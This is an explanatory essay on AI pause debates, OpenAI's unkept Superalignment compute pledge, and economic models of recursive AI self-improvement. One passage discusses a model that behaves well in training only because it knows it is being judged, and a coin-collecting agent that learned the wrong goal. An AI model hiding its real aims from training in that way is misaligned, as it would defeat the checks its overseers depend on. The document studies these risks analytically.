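Grace disagreed with the many opponents who believed that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. She listed technologies that people had held back out of caution or on ethical grounds, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. The American drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Without signing an agreement, countries with very different cultures declined to edit the genes of human babies, and a scientist in China who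 did so went to prison. Valuable technologies also stall when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

Nuclear power is a better precedent for AI than human cloning. Human cloning never had large companies behind it or customers waiting, whereas nuclear power had both and still slowed down.

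### Coordination without a world government

Grace argued that much coordination is unlike the treaty she thought her opponents pictured, which every country is tempted to break. For example, the whole world coordinates on not eating sand because hardly anyone wants to eat it. If advanced AI would kill the people who build it, spreading accurate information might achieve much of the coordination needed. Stigma and local laws could add to this without a central organizer.

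The harder case is a rival who is willing to gamble. Here Grace used a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. This is an ordinary arms race, and each player does better by building whatever the other does. Grace then added a chance that any building at all destroys everything both players have. At 50 percent, each player should copy the other. Working her payoffs through for other probabilities gives this:

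| Chance that building ends in disaster | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

In the middle row, two players who trust each other can both hold back, and neither has a reason to cheat.

Grace warned that her numbers were invented, and the lower boundary depends heavily on her choice to count the disaster as a loss of only 10 units. If the loss is 100 units, that boundary falls from 45 percent to about 8 percent. The upper boundary stays at 90 percent however bad the disaster is, because in this game a second builder adds no danger beyond what the first has created. A real race probably does add danger, since each side has a reason to cut corners.

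In another of her models, Grace gave unaligned AI a 7 percent chance of causing doom, assumed that the rival put all its effort into speed, and let half of each player's safety work carry over to the other. The player's best choice was still to put all its effort into safety and lose the race, because a fairly safe win for the rival was worth more than an unsafe win of its own. Grace said these models probably weren't very good. They are enough to refute the claim that racing always makes sense when a rival is racing, but they don't show which game real developers are in.

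### The letter of March 2023

Three months after Grace's essay, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It was dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The signatories wanted every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose it.

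The signatories wanted a limited pause, not a halt to all AI development. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Governments would meanwhile set up regulators, track large stocks of computing power, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research.

The letter based part of its case on OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published shortly before. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems generally smarter than humans.) OpenAI had said it might "at some point" be important for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models. The letter responded, "That point is now."

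Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause. The institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures. No leading laboratory paused in response.

Even some people who sympathized with the signatories doubted that a six-month pause would have changed much. In September 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, hosted a debate on pausing AI. The writer Scott Alexander summarized it in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but nobody argued for the letter's proposal. Alexander called the letter a compromise that people had signed in support of various stronger positions. He added that most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare before training their next big models anyway.

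The proposal also combined two rules that can conflict, a six-month period and the standard "safe beyond a reasonable doubt." The letter did not specify what should happen if the six months ended before anyone had met the standard. The institute's September 2025 statement dropped the fixed period. Its signatories, more than 134,000 by the institute's count, asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

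### What piles up during a pause

The most common technical objection to a pause was that it would create an overhang. Chips would keep improving while developers stood still, so AI capabilities could jump when the pause ended, and a sudden jump would be more dangerous than gradual progress. Before the letter appeared, OpenAI had already used this argument in favor of moving quickly. *Planning for AGI and beyond* reported that many people at OpenAI thought AGI would be safest if it came early and then developed slowly, partly because there would be less unused computing power to make a sudden jump possible.

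In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in that September's debate, noted that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, a developer who spends the same sum on every new model could use about twice as much compute on a model trained two and a half years from now as on one trained today.

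| Year | Largest model without a pause | Largest model with a five-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1, then 4 when the pause ends |
| 7.5 | 8 | 8 |

Both developers reach 4 units in year five. But the one that never paused has had two and a half years to find faults in a 2-unit model and test remedies, while the other goes straight from 1 to 4. After a ten-year pause, the jump would be sixteenfold.

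By the same arithmetic, the six-month pause proposed in the letter would lead to a much smaller jump, because the same money would buy only about 15 percent more compute at the end of it. The actual jump would be larger if companies stockpiled chips during the pause or researchers kept finding better algorithms. On the other hand, Belrose herself expected progress to be gradual by default because returns to compute diminish fairly sharply, and this would also make a jump after a pause smaller.

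*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published by AI Impacts in December 2023, tested the overhang argument against history. Among several hundred graphs of technological progress, the closest match was the land speed record. Record speeds stopped rising in 1939 because of the war, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. When a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, speeds rose very fast for two years, but they did not quite return to the old trend, and progress soon stopped again.

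AI Impacts suggested several reasons why such leaps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Biologists, for instance, ended their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genes from different organisms, by replacing it with strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, who may be slow to return. And if AI companies are among the main buyers of advanced chips, chips will improve more slowly while those companies buy fewer of them.

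This is reasonable evidence that a pause doesn't normally lead to a leap, but it doesn't rule one out. Outside events rarely stop a technology while its most important input keeps improving, so probably only a few of those graphs could have shown an overhang. A reader of the AI Impacts blog also pointed out that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses.

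Some opponents of a pause worry that it could become indefinite. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett divided past moratoriums into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite bans, and he thought an indefinite ban on AI would probably do more harm than good. In Alexander's summary of the argument, a long ban would either collapse and release the overhang or need increasingly harsh international enforcement to survive.

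### Pauses that bind only the careful

Another objection was that only careful developers would obey a pause. Belrose predicted that a pause in some Western countries would push research toward places with looser rules. Illegal laboratories would rent computing power abroad, the researchers least concerned about safety would join foreign companies, and governments outside the pause would invest heavily to get ahead. Companies subject to the pause would exploit loopholes, for example by building a model that had fewer parameters (adjustable internal numbers) than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently.

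The letter's signatories had asked for a verifiable pause that included all key actors, so a pause that bound only careful developers would not have met their request. That is a fair reply about the design, but it does not show that anyone could have achieved such a pause. Participants in the debate broadly agreed that a serious attempt would involve governments tracking high-performance chips at home and refusing to export them to countries that did not join.

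David Manheim, who favored a regulatory agency for AI, argued that most treaties do some good even when they fall short, and cited the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. Belrose replied that AGI would be far more useful than anything countries had agreed to give up. She opposed even a worldwide pause, because she feared that a body strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. Alexander found this unlikely, since global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or they don't work.

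The objection is also weaker when the careful developer is ahead. Suppose it is about to build dangerous AI and its nearest rival is two years behind. It can spend almost two years on safety and still get there first. Alexander called this a "surgical pause", and a single leading company could carry it out without a treaty. But it is hard to know when danger is near and how large the lead is. If the company overestimates its lead by a year, its rival may get there first.

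### Whether alignment research needs stronger models

Belrose argued mainly that a pause would damage the research it was meant to help. Engineers get complicated systems right by watching them fail, correcting them and trying again. A pause would confine alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought people could already align pretty well. If she was right, slowing down might gain no time, as in the last row of the invented figures for the safety range.

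Belrose pointed to the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, which she called the last "pause". Researchers then had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, so they produced theory, much of which she considered useless or misleading. Progress came later, with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Such methods make models more useful as well as better behaved, which she took as evidence that alignment and capability are almost inseparable.

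The comparison with the years before 2020 is weak because researchers then had no general model to study. In a pause that began in 2023, they would have had GPT-4 and many untried experiments to run on it. They might run out of useful work in a ten-year pause, but that is unlikely in six months. Alexander accepted that advanced models help safety research, and concluded that the best time to pause is just before AI becomes dangerous, when the models available for study are strongest. OpenAI partly agreed with Belrose, reporting in the planning document that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. But it also wanted safety progress to increase relative to capability progress, which would make little sense if the two could not advance at different rates.

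Belrose also based her optimism on what she called the white box argument. Most children grow up to be fairly decent even though nobody can read or rewire their brains connection by connection, whereas developers can inspect and change every number inside a neural network. Developers change the numbers with gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts each one slightly to improve the network's score. A secret plan to commit murder would not improve the score, so she thought training would almost certainly weaken it.

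Critics replied that gradient descent corrects only what affects the score. If a model behaves well in training because it knows that people are judging it, nothing in its score would lead training to change its real aims. The developers of the coin-collecting agent described earlier had full access to its internals, but the wrong goal scored as well as the right one during training. The agent was not hiding anything, so it doesn't show that deception is likely, but it does show that developers can have full access to a model's internals without understanding what it has learned.

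Alexander recorded this dispute as unresolved. After the debate, Manheim concluded that the two sides differed mostly in their predictions and much less in their values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and most of those who did not expect it to go well were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. If he was right, better measurements of how models behave could change minds on both sides.

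### Andreessen and the price of delay

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and co-author of the first widely used web browser, rejected calls for restraint. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, asserted that "everything good is downstream of growth". He argued that growth comes from technology and that free markets are the best way to produce it. In passages that Fortune (2023) quoted, he wrote that any deceleration of AI would cost lives, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them "is a form of murder".

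He was right that caution can kill. Grace's example of the strep A vaccine supports his case as much as hers. It shows that regulators can hold back a valuable technology for decades, but hundreds of thousands of people may die of the disease each year in the meantime, so the precedent doesn't necessarily justify restraint.

But Andreessen counted only the deaths that delay would cause. A columnist in Fortune (2023) asked about the lives AI might end, and whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine. The March letter, at least, would have left existing medical systems alone. By the earlier calculation for people now alive, one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to about a year's deaths. A six-month pause would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than about half a percentage point, even if advanced AI would end death from aging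 and disease as soon as it arrived.

The claim that growth solves problems has often been right, but mostly about problems that left people time to respond. Smog and acid rain did visible damage for years before anyone fixed them. If an AI failure quickly took control away from people, nobody would be able to fix it.

Alexander made a gloomier case against long delay. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, and the chance of catastrophe or severe decline within a century without AI at more than 50 percent, mainly because of engineered diseases and failing institutions. The second is what Bostrom called a state risk. Spread evenly, 50 percent over a century is about 0.7 percent a year, so a five-year pause would add three to four percentage points to that risk. Alexander expected most of the danger to come after those five years, and he still thought short, carefully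 designed pauses could be worthwhile.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

A month after the manifesto, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, replied with a long essay that agreed in part with each side. *My techno-optimism* (2023) argues that delaying technology does great harm, but that AI is "fundamentally different from other tech" and deserves unusual care. Buterin proposed to keep accelerating but to choose the direction, an approach he called "d/acc". Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quoted his explanation that the *d* could stand for defensive, decentralized or differential.

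The idea is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, with an additional condition. Buterin asked whether a technology makes it easier for people to protect themselves than to attack others, and whether it does so without concentrating power. In his view, both those who wanted to stop AI and those who wanted to speed it up had too many plans that relied on a small group to use extreme power wisely. His November 2024 talk *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024) covered fields such as computer security, defense against disease, tools that help the public judge what is true, and decentralized AI.

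Vitalik Buterin thought that conditions favoring defense also produce better governments. In an interview, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he contrasted island powers, which were safe enough to value freedom and trade, with the peoples of the Mongolian steppe, who had to conquer or be conquered. The history is debatable, since Britain was safe on its island and still conquered a large part of the world.

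Defensive technology appeals to those who doubt that alignment will succeed, because secure software and rapid vaccine production would help protect people even from a misaligned system. They are a form of containment outside the laboratory. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had also put containment at the center of a book published that September.

Buterin's two conditions often conflict when applied to AI itself. A powerful model that anyone can run spreads power widely, but it may help attackers as much as defenders. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, helps whoever uses it first. Accelerating defense also works only if the defenses arrive in time, so the question of how fast AI should advance remains.

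### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, while others argued about slowing AI development, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI pledged it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The company seemed to avoid the argument by setting aside resources for control research without committing to slow its work on more capable AI.

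The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its work into the company's wider research. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

Days later, Kahn (2024), citing unnamed sources, reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company had never delivered that share. According to Quartz's summary, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, and the team's budget never came close to 20 percent. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment. A later investigation by *The New Yorker* put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, as summarized in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI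 safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

The wording of the pledge makes it harder to say how far OpenAI fell short. If the company had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, it would have owed the team 20 units by July 2027. At an even rate, the team would have received only about 4 units by the time it broke up. A small first-year budget is therefore compatible with the promise, if the company meant to give much more later. It is harder to explain in this way why the company refused requests from a team that was far below its total, and dissolving the team left nobody to receive the rest.

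The 20 units would also have been a shrinking share of OpenAI's compute. If the company's total had doubled every year, they would have fallen from 20 percent of it in 2023 to 1.25 percent by July 2027. A growing company commits much less compute by promising a fifth of what it already has than by promising a fifth of what it has each year.

This is one team at one company, and much of the account rests on anonymous sources, so it cannot show that allocation always fails. It also leaves open whether the team would have made progress with the full amount. But the case undermines the idea that allocation does not slow capability development. The same chips could be training the next product, so a company that keeps such a promise gives up some capability in the short run, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to delay. Outsiders had little chance of noticing a shortfall while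 the team existed because they could not see how OpenAI divided its chips.

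## Models of AI research that speeds itself up, 2023 to 2025

Both sides of the pause debate made claims about how much time there would be to react to more capable AI, but they had little basis for calculating it. Good had argued that machines able to design machines would set off an intelligence explosion, and Bostrom had shown that this depends on how quickly further improvement gets harder. Between 2023 and 2025, economists and forecasters expressed that dependence as a condition they could check against data on AI research.

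### The condition for an explosion

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates how AI research could speed itself up with the example of an AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of its software, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four copies need four and a half months. Progress slows in this case because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, while the number of copies only doubles.

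If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50% more than the one before, then the second doubling takes a month and a half and each later one takes less time than the one before. In this model, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months, so some limit must apply before then. Doublings speed up only if each takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

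Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from an equation that economists commonly use for research of any kind. Leaving compute aside for the moment, it looks like this:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ ÷ A^β.

A is the quality of AI software, L is the amount of research labor, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the workforce speeds up progress by about 52 percent. The exponent β (beta) is above zero because people find the easy improvements first. If β is 0.5, each doubling of software quality slows progress by about 29 percent for a workforce of the same size.

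While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Software then improves at a steady rate if the gain from extra researchers just offsets the growing difficulty, and each doubling of research effort yields λ ÷ β doublings of software. This ratio is *r*, the returns to software research. Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does any of the work by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown.

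Once AI systems do all the research, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labor from the same chips. L therefore grows in step with A, and replacing L with A in the equation gives a growth rate proportional to

A^(λ − β).

If λ is larger than β, *r* is above 1 and each improvement makes the next one come faster. If λ is smaller, *r* is below 1 and progress slows, even though the AI workforce keeps growing.

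If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a month, the tenth takes a little over half a month, and the whole infinite series takes about 15 months. If λ is 0.4 instead, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the last. Progress doesn't explode in this case, but software still doubles about ten times in those 15 months, which makes it roughly a thousand times better.

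The two cases are also hard to tell apart early on. After three months, software has doubled 3.2 times in the first case and 2.8 times in the second, a difference too small for real measurements of software progress to detect reliably.

### From partial to full automation

AI will probably take over research gradually. Davidson (2023) modeled this transition in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a study for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. He asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of the world's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of it.

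He measured the gap in *effective compute*, which is physical computing power multiplied by the quality of the software. (One calculation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software.) His best guess was that training the second kind of AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, although he found anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. Developers could reach that amount by spending more money, buying better chips or improving their software.

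Davidson's simple calculation, based on human investment alone, put the transition at eight years. Adding more realistic obstacles raised this to about 12. Letting AI take over a growing share of research and of the wider economy lowered it to about five, so in his best-guess case AI's own contribution cut the transition by more than half. He then ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he thought plausible. The median was just under three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than 12.5 years.

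*Takeoff speeds report*, the first part of the full study, explains why the length of this period matters for control. A shorter period leaves less time to notice clear evidence of danger. It also leaves less time for what is probably the most useful alignment research, which studies systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. Economic statistics may give no warning, since regulation or equipment shortages can hold back AI's economic effect while its abilities keep growing.

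Davidson assumed that the methods of 2020 could have produced human-level AI with enough compute, and that better algorithms only reduce the amount needed. Someone who thinks human-level AI needs a fundamentally new idea can therefore disregard his dates. The model also doesn't predict when an AI system would become able to deceive people, which matters more for control than the percentage of office work it can do.

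### What the data say about *r*

Eth and Davidson, whose paper the research organization Forethought published, took most of their figures from Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI. For image recognition, Epoch found that the compute needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. It used the number of people publishing in the field as a measure of research effort. Each doubling of effort went with about 1.4 doublings of efficiency, and the plausible range ran from 0.8 to 2.4. Other fields gave quite different results:

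| Field | Estimated *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a way of finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles of a standard type | 3.5 |
| Algorithms of all kinds | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson estimated the last figure themselves, and it is very rough. They divided 28 percent, a typical yearly improvement in algorithms, by about 7 percent, the yearly growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

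The image recognition figure is the most relevant of these, but it covers an older kind of AI, and it relies on a count of authors, which doesn't reflect how good or how busy they were. The figure also measures the cost of training a system, whereas the feedback loop depends on how much useful work the trained system can do. Eth and Davidson argued that the true value for modern AI could be higher, because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper. They estimated a range of about 1 to 4, and lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the supply of chips stops growing. They put the probability of an explosion in those conditions at 30 to 60 percent if people did nothing to prevent it.

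Davidson and Houlden, in the second Forethought paper, started from the same 1.4 and set out their adjustments one by one:

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, image recognition | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger machines on which to discover new methods | 1.7 |
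| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure of 1.2 is much less certain than it looks in the table. Each adjustment is partly a guess, and most are larger than the difference between 1.2 and 1. Without the second increase, which accounts for improvements made after the main training, the result would be about 0.8, implying a slowdown instead of an explosion. Without the last reduction, it would be 1.7.

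Davidson and Houlden dealt with this by letting *r* range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three on either side of their median. On the logarithmic scale they used, about 58 percent of that range lies above 1, which matches the roughly 60 percent probability they gave to progress accelerating. The probability therefore depends on how wide a range they chose as well as on what Epoch measured. The data make an explosion a serious possibility but don't show that it is more likely than not.

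### How fast and how far

An explosion can be brief or start slowly, so *r* alone does not determine how much progress happens in a year. Davidson and Houlden also needed estimates of how much faster research would go on the first day of full automation and how far software could improve before reaching its limits.

To estimate how much AI would speed up research, Davidson and Houlden imagined a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This provides 900 times as much labor, but research speeds up by less because it also depends on compute and because parallel work overlaps. In their simple economic model, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by 2.8 times, and having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up by 5.5 times, for a combined speed-up of about 15 times. In a survey conducted by others, five AI researchers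 gave answers that implied speed-ups of between 10 and 28 times, depending on how the interviewer worded the question. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious median of eight times, with a range of two to 32.

The second number is mostly guesswork. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that training the first AI able to do all the research would take about 10,000 times as many calculations as a human brain performs while a person grows up and learns a profession. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore allow a 10,000-fold improvement, and the paper's authors thought software could go well beyond the brain. They put the limit six to 16 tenfold improvements away, equivalent to six to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. One of them later agreed with a critic on LessWrong that the real uncertainty was much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions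 more likely than the paper suggests.

They assumed that *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it reaches 1 a sixth of the way there. With the limit ten years' worth of progress away, acceleration would therefore end after less than two years' worth, and progress would then slow.

Thousands of simulated runs gave these probabilities:

| Amount of AI progress, at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
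|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years of AI progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, and the first version of ChatGPT. In the model, this much progress would happen on a fixed stock of chips, starting from AI systems that already do the work of human researchers.

Much of that 60 percent has little to do with an explosion. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software accounts for half of recent AI progress and more chips for the other half. If software improves eight times as fast as before and then holds that pace, with *r* at exactly 1, a year brings eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress. The sudden arrival of an enormous workforce is enough to take the company past the three-year mark, and the feedback loop matters more for whether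 it reaches ten years' worth.

Other forecasters disagree with these results in both directions. The median forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has faster progress than about 80 percent of Davidson and Houlden's simulated runs. The economic forecasters Erdil and Barnett doubted that a software explosion would last beyond a single tenfold improvement in algorithms.

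Training time could also slow the loop, because the largest models take months to train and AI researchers cannot use a better successor until its training is finished. Eth and Davidson replied that a company could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs fit into 20 months, or into eight months at 75 percent. But efficiency used to shorten runs can't also be used to make models stronger, so the loop needs a higher *r* to keep accelerating. Davidson estimated that retraining would make it take up to three times as long to reach superhuman AI, but would probably not prevent it.

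Davidson and Houlden also assumed that nobody stops to understand new developments, check that they are safe or get legal advice. This is a reasonable way to find out how fast the technology could advance, but it means their figures apply to a company that has already decided not to put control first.

### Whether clever researchers can do without chips

The main objection to the idea that AI research could rapidly speed itself up is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need compute. A thousand brilliant researchers sharing one small computer would spend most of their time waiting for it. If the supply of chips is fixed, additional AI systems may soon have nothing useful to do.

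How serious this is depends on what economists call the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, labor and compute are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. Below 1, they are complements, like drivers and trucks, and extra labor runs into a ceiling. The following invented figures give labor and compute equal weight and hold compute fixed:

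| Labor multiplied by | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

In the first column, even infinitely many researchers would only double the research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for the feedback loop. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that λ must be larger than β. If σ is exactly 1, only labor's share of λ counts. In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, an equal split between labor and compute lowers the 0.6 to 0.3, so each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last instead of 7 percent less. Davidson and Houlden assumed a σ of 1, and their estimate of 1.2 for *r* already includes this discount. If σ is below 1,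 software can explode only if ideas get easier to find as it improves. But in that case human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu found fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ from the behavior of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies responded by buying much more compute per employee. This suggests that compute and researchers are substitutes. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, far above the threshold.

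The second model differs only in counting experiments near the size of the frontier model, because experiments may have to grow with the best models to reveal anything about them. A fixed amount of compute buys fewer of these experiments each year. Although computation became cheaper, the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. With the same data, this model gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

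So the same records support an explosion or rule it out, depending on what counts as an experiment. Neither result deserves much confidence. The data contain only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the headcounts include sales and office staff. Whitfill and Wu could not observe how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second model, because it fixes in advance the number of near-frontier experiments each company could run. It also makes training compute part of both the explanation and the quantity being explained, so the model's very close fit to the data is less impressive than it looks.

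The higher estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1 but too close to distinguish from it.

A σ of exactly zero is hard to believe. The companies hired many more people over the decade, while under the paper's assumption the number of near-frontier experiments hardly changed. If those people added nothing, software progress should have slowed markedly, and the companies wasted a lot of money on salaries. A value between zero and 1 is much more plausible and would still eventually stop an explosion.

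Eth and Davidson had offered several ways around the compute bottleneck. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. AI systems doing the research could catch errors before a run begins and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. They could also work on prompting and other methods that use little compute. Small experiments can sometimes stand in for large ones, too. OpenAI, for example, had accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

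The first of these replies is weaker than it seems. As Whitfill and Wu pointed out, an algorithm that makes experiments twice as efficient also makes training the frontier model twice as efficient, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Eth and Davidson conceded that experiments on a system the size of GPT-3 may reveal little about one many generations ahead. The GPT-4 example is stronger evidence, but predicting how a known method will perform at a larger size is easier than finding out whether a new method works there. Much of the disagreement is about how often small experiments mislead, which laboratories could test by comparing their small-scale results with the results from the large models they built.

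Later theoretical work has refined the question but not settled it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labor, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers and compute for training as separate bottlenecks, any of which could weaken the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines how far AI labor can replace human labor, but explicitly does not address when a shortage of compute for training or experiments would prevent an intelligence explosion.

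### What follows for priorities

Eth and Davidson suggested that companies commit to a limit on how much AI may speed up their research, for example five times the recent pace, unless certain precautions are in place. These include security good enough to keep out hostile governments, checks that a misaligned system cannot tamper with its successors, and approval from outsiders for the riskiest decisions. On Davidson and Houlden's median guess of an eightfold speed-up, a company would exceed the fivefold limit on the first day of full automation, before the feedback loop had added any further speed. Anyone who accepts the limit therefore has to build the safeguards while people are still doing most of the research, and this conclusion hardly depends on *r*.

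Full automation would also be an unusually good time to put more labor into control. A company with 900 times its former research labor could assign a tenth of it to control, which would be 90 times its entire former research workforce. Whether this helps depends on whether people can trust and check the results, and on whether control research gets harder faster than capability research. Davidson and Houlden's model tracks only capability. If control research has lower returns, an equal share of the labor will not keep it level with capability.

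If *r* is well above 1, most of the progress comes in a short period near the end, when people have the least time to respond. Rules based on how much computing hardware a company has would not catch this growth, because it would happen on chips the company already had, so regulators would need to see what is happening inside the laboratory.

A fixed pause for checking would have a surprisingly large effect. If people required two weeks to examine the system after every doubling, no doubling could take less than two weeks, however fast the AI worked. Growth would still be fast, but it could no longer accelerate without limit. The pauses would slow progress only a little at first, when doublings take months, but a great deal later, when doublings would otherwise take days. A rival that skipped the checks would also pull ahead most quickly at that later stage.

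If *r* is close to 1, modest decisions could determine whether progress speeds up or dies down. Eth and Davidson compared this to the COVID-19 pandemic, when many countries kept the spread roughly level for long periods by tightening restrictions as infections rose and relaxing them as infections fell. People might do the same with AI, either deliberately or by reacting to each alarm. But it would be hard to tell whether *r* is above or below 1, since an *r* of 0.8 and an *r* of 1.2 look almost identical for the first few months. This is a strong reason to measure software progress continuously, as Eth and Davidson proposed, and to share the results with trusted outsiders.

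**If *r* is below 1**, or if compute is a firm bottleneck, people have more time and better tools. Progress depends on new chips, which are expensive to make and hard to hide, so limits on hardware would work, though not immediately. Eth and Davidson calculated that with *r* at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would still become about 30 times better in a bit under a year without new chips. Freezing hardware once AI can do the research would therefore leave about a year of rapid progress.

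Even if the feedback loop in software fizzles out, AI might still accelerate its own progress through hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, argue that AI could also set off a feedback loop by designing better chips, and a broader one by taking over the whole process of producing them. Those loops would probably start more gradually than one in software. A software explosion would tend to concentrate power in one company or country, whereas the broadest loop would involve many industries in many countries, so more governments would have a chance to intervene.

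## Whether restraint is possible in a race, or needed at all, 2025

A company that stops to examine its systems after every doubling falls behind one that doesn't. Many people who accept that advanced AI is dangerous conclude from this that nobody can realistically put control first while rivals press ahead. Others doubt that control needs to come first, because they expect AI to spread slowly or today's methods to stall. In 2025, the American government argued for winning the race, and several well-known computer scientists argued that people were exaggerating the danger.

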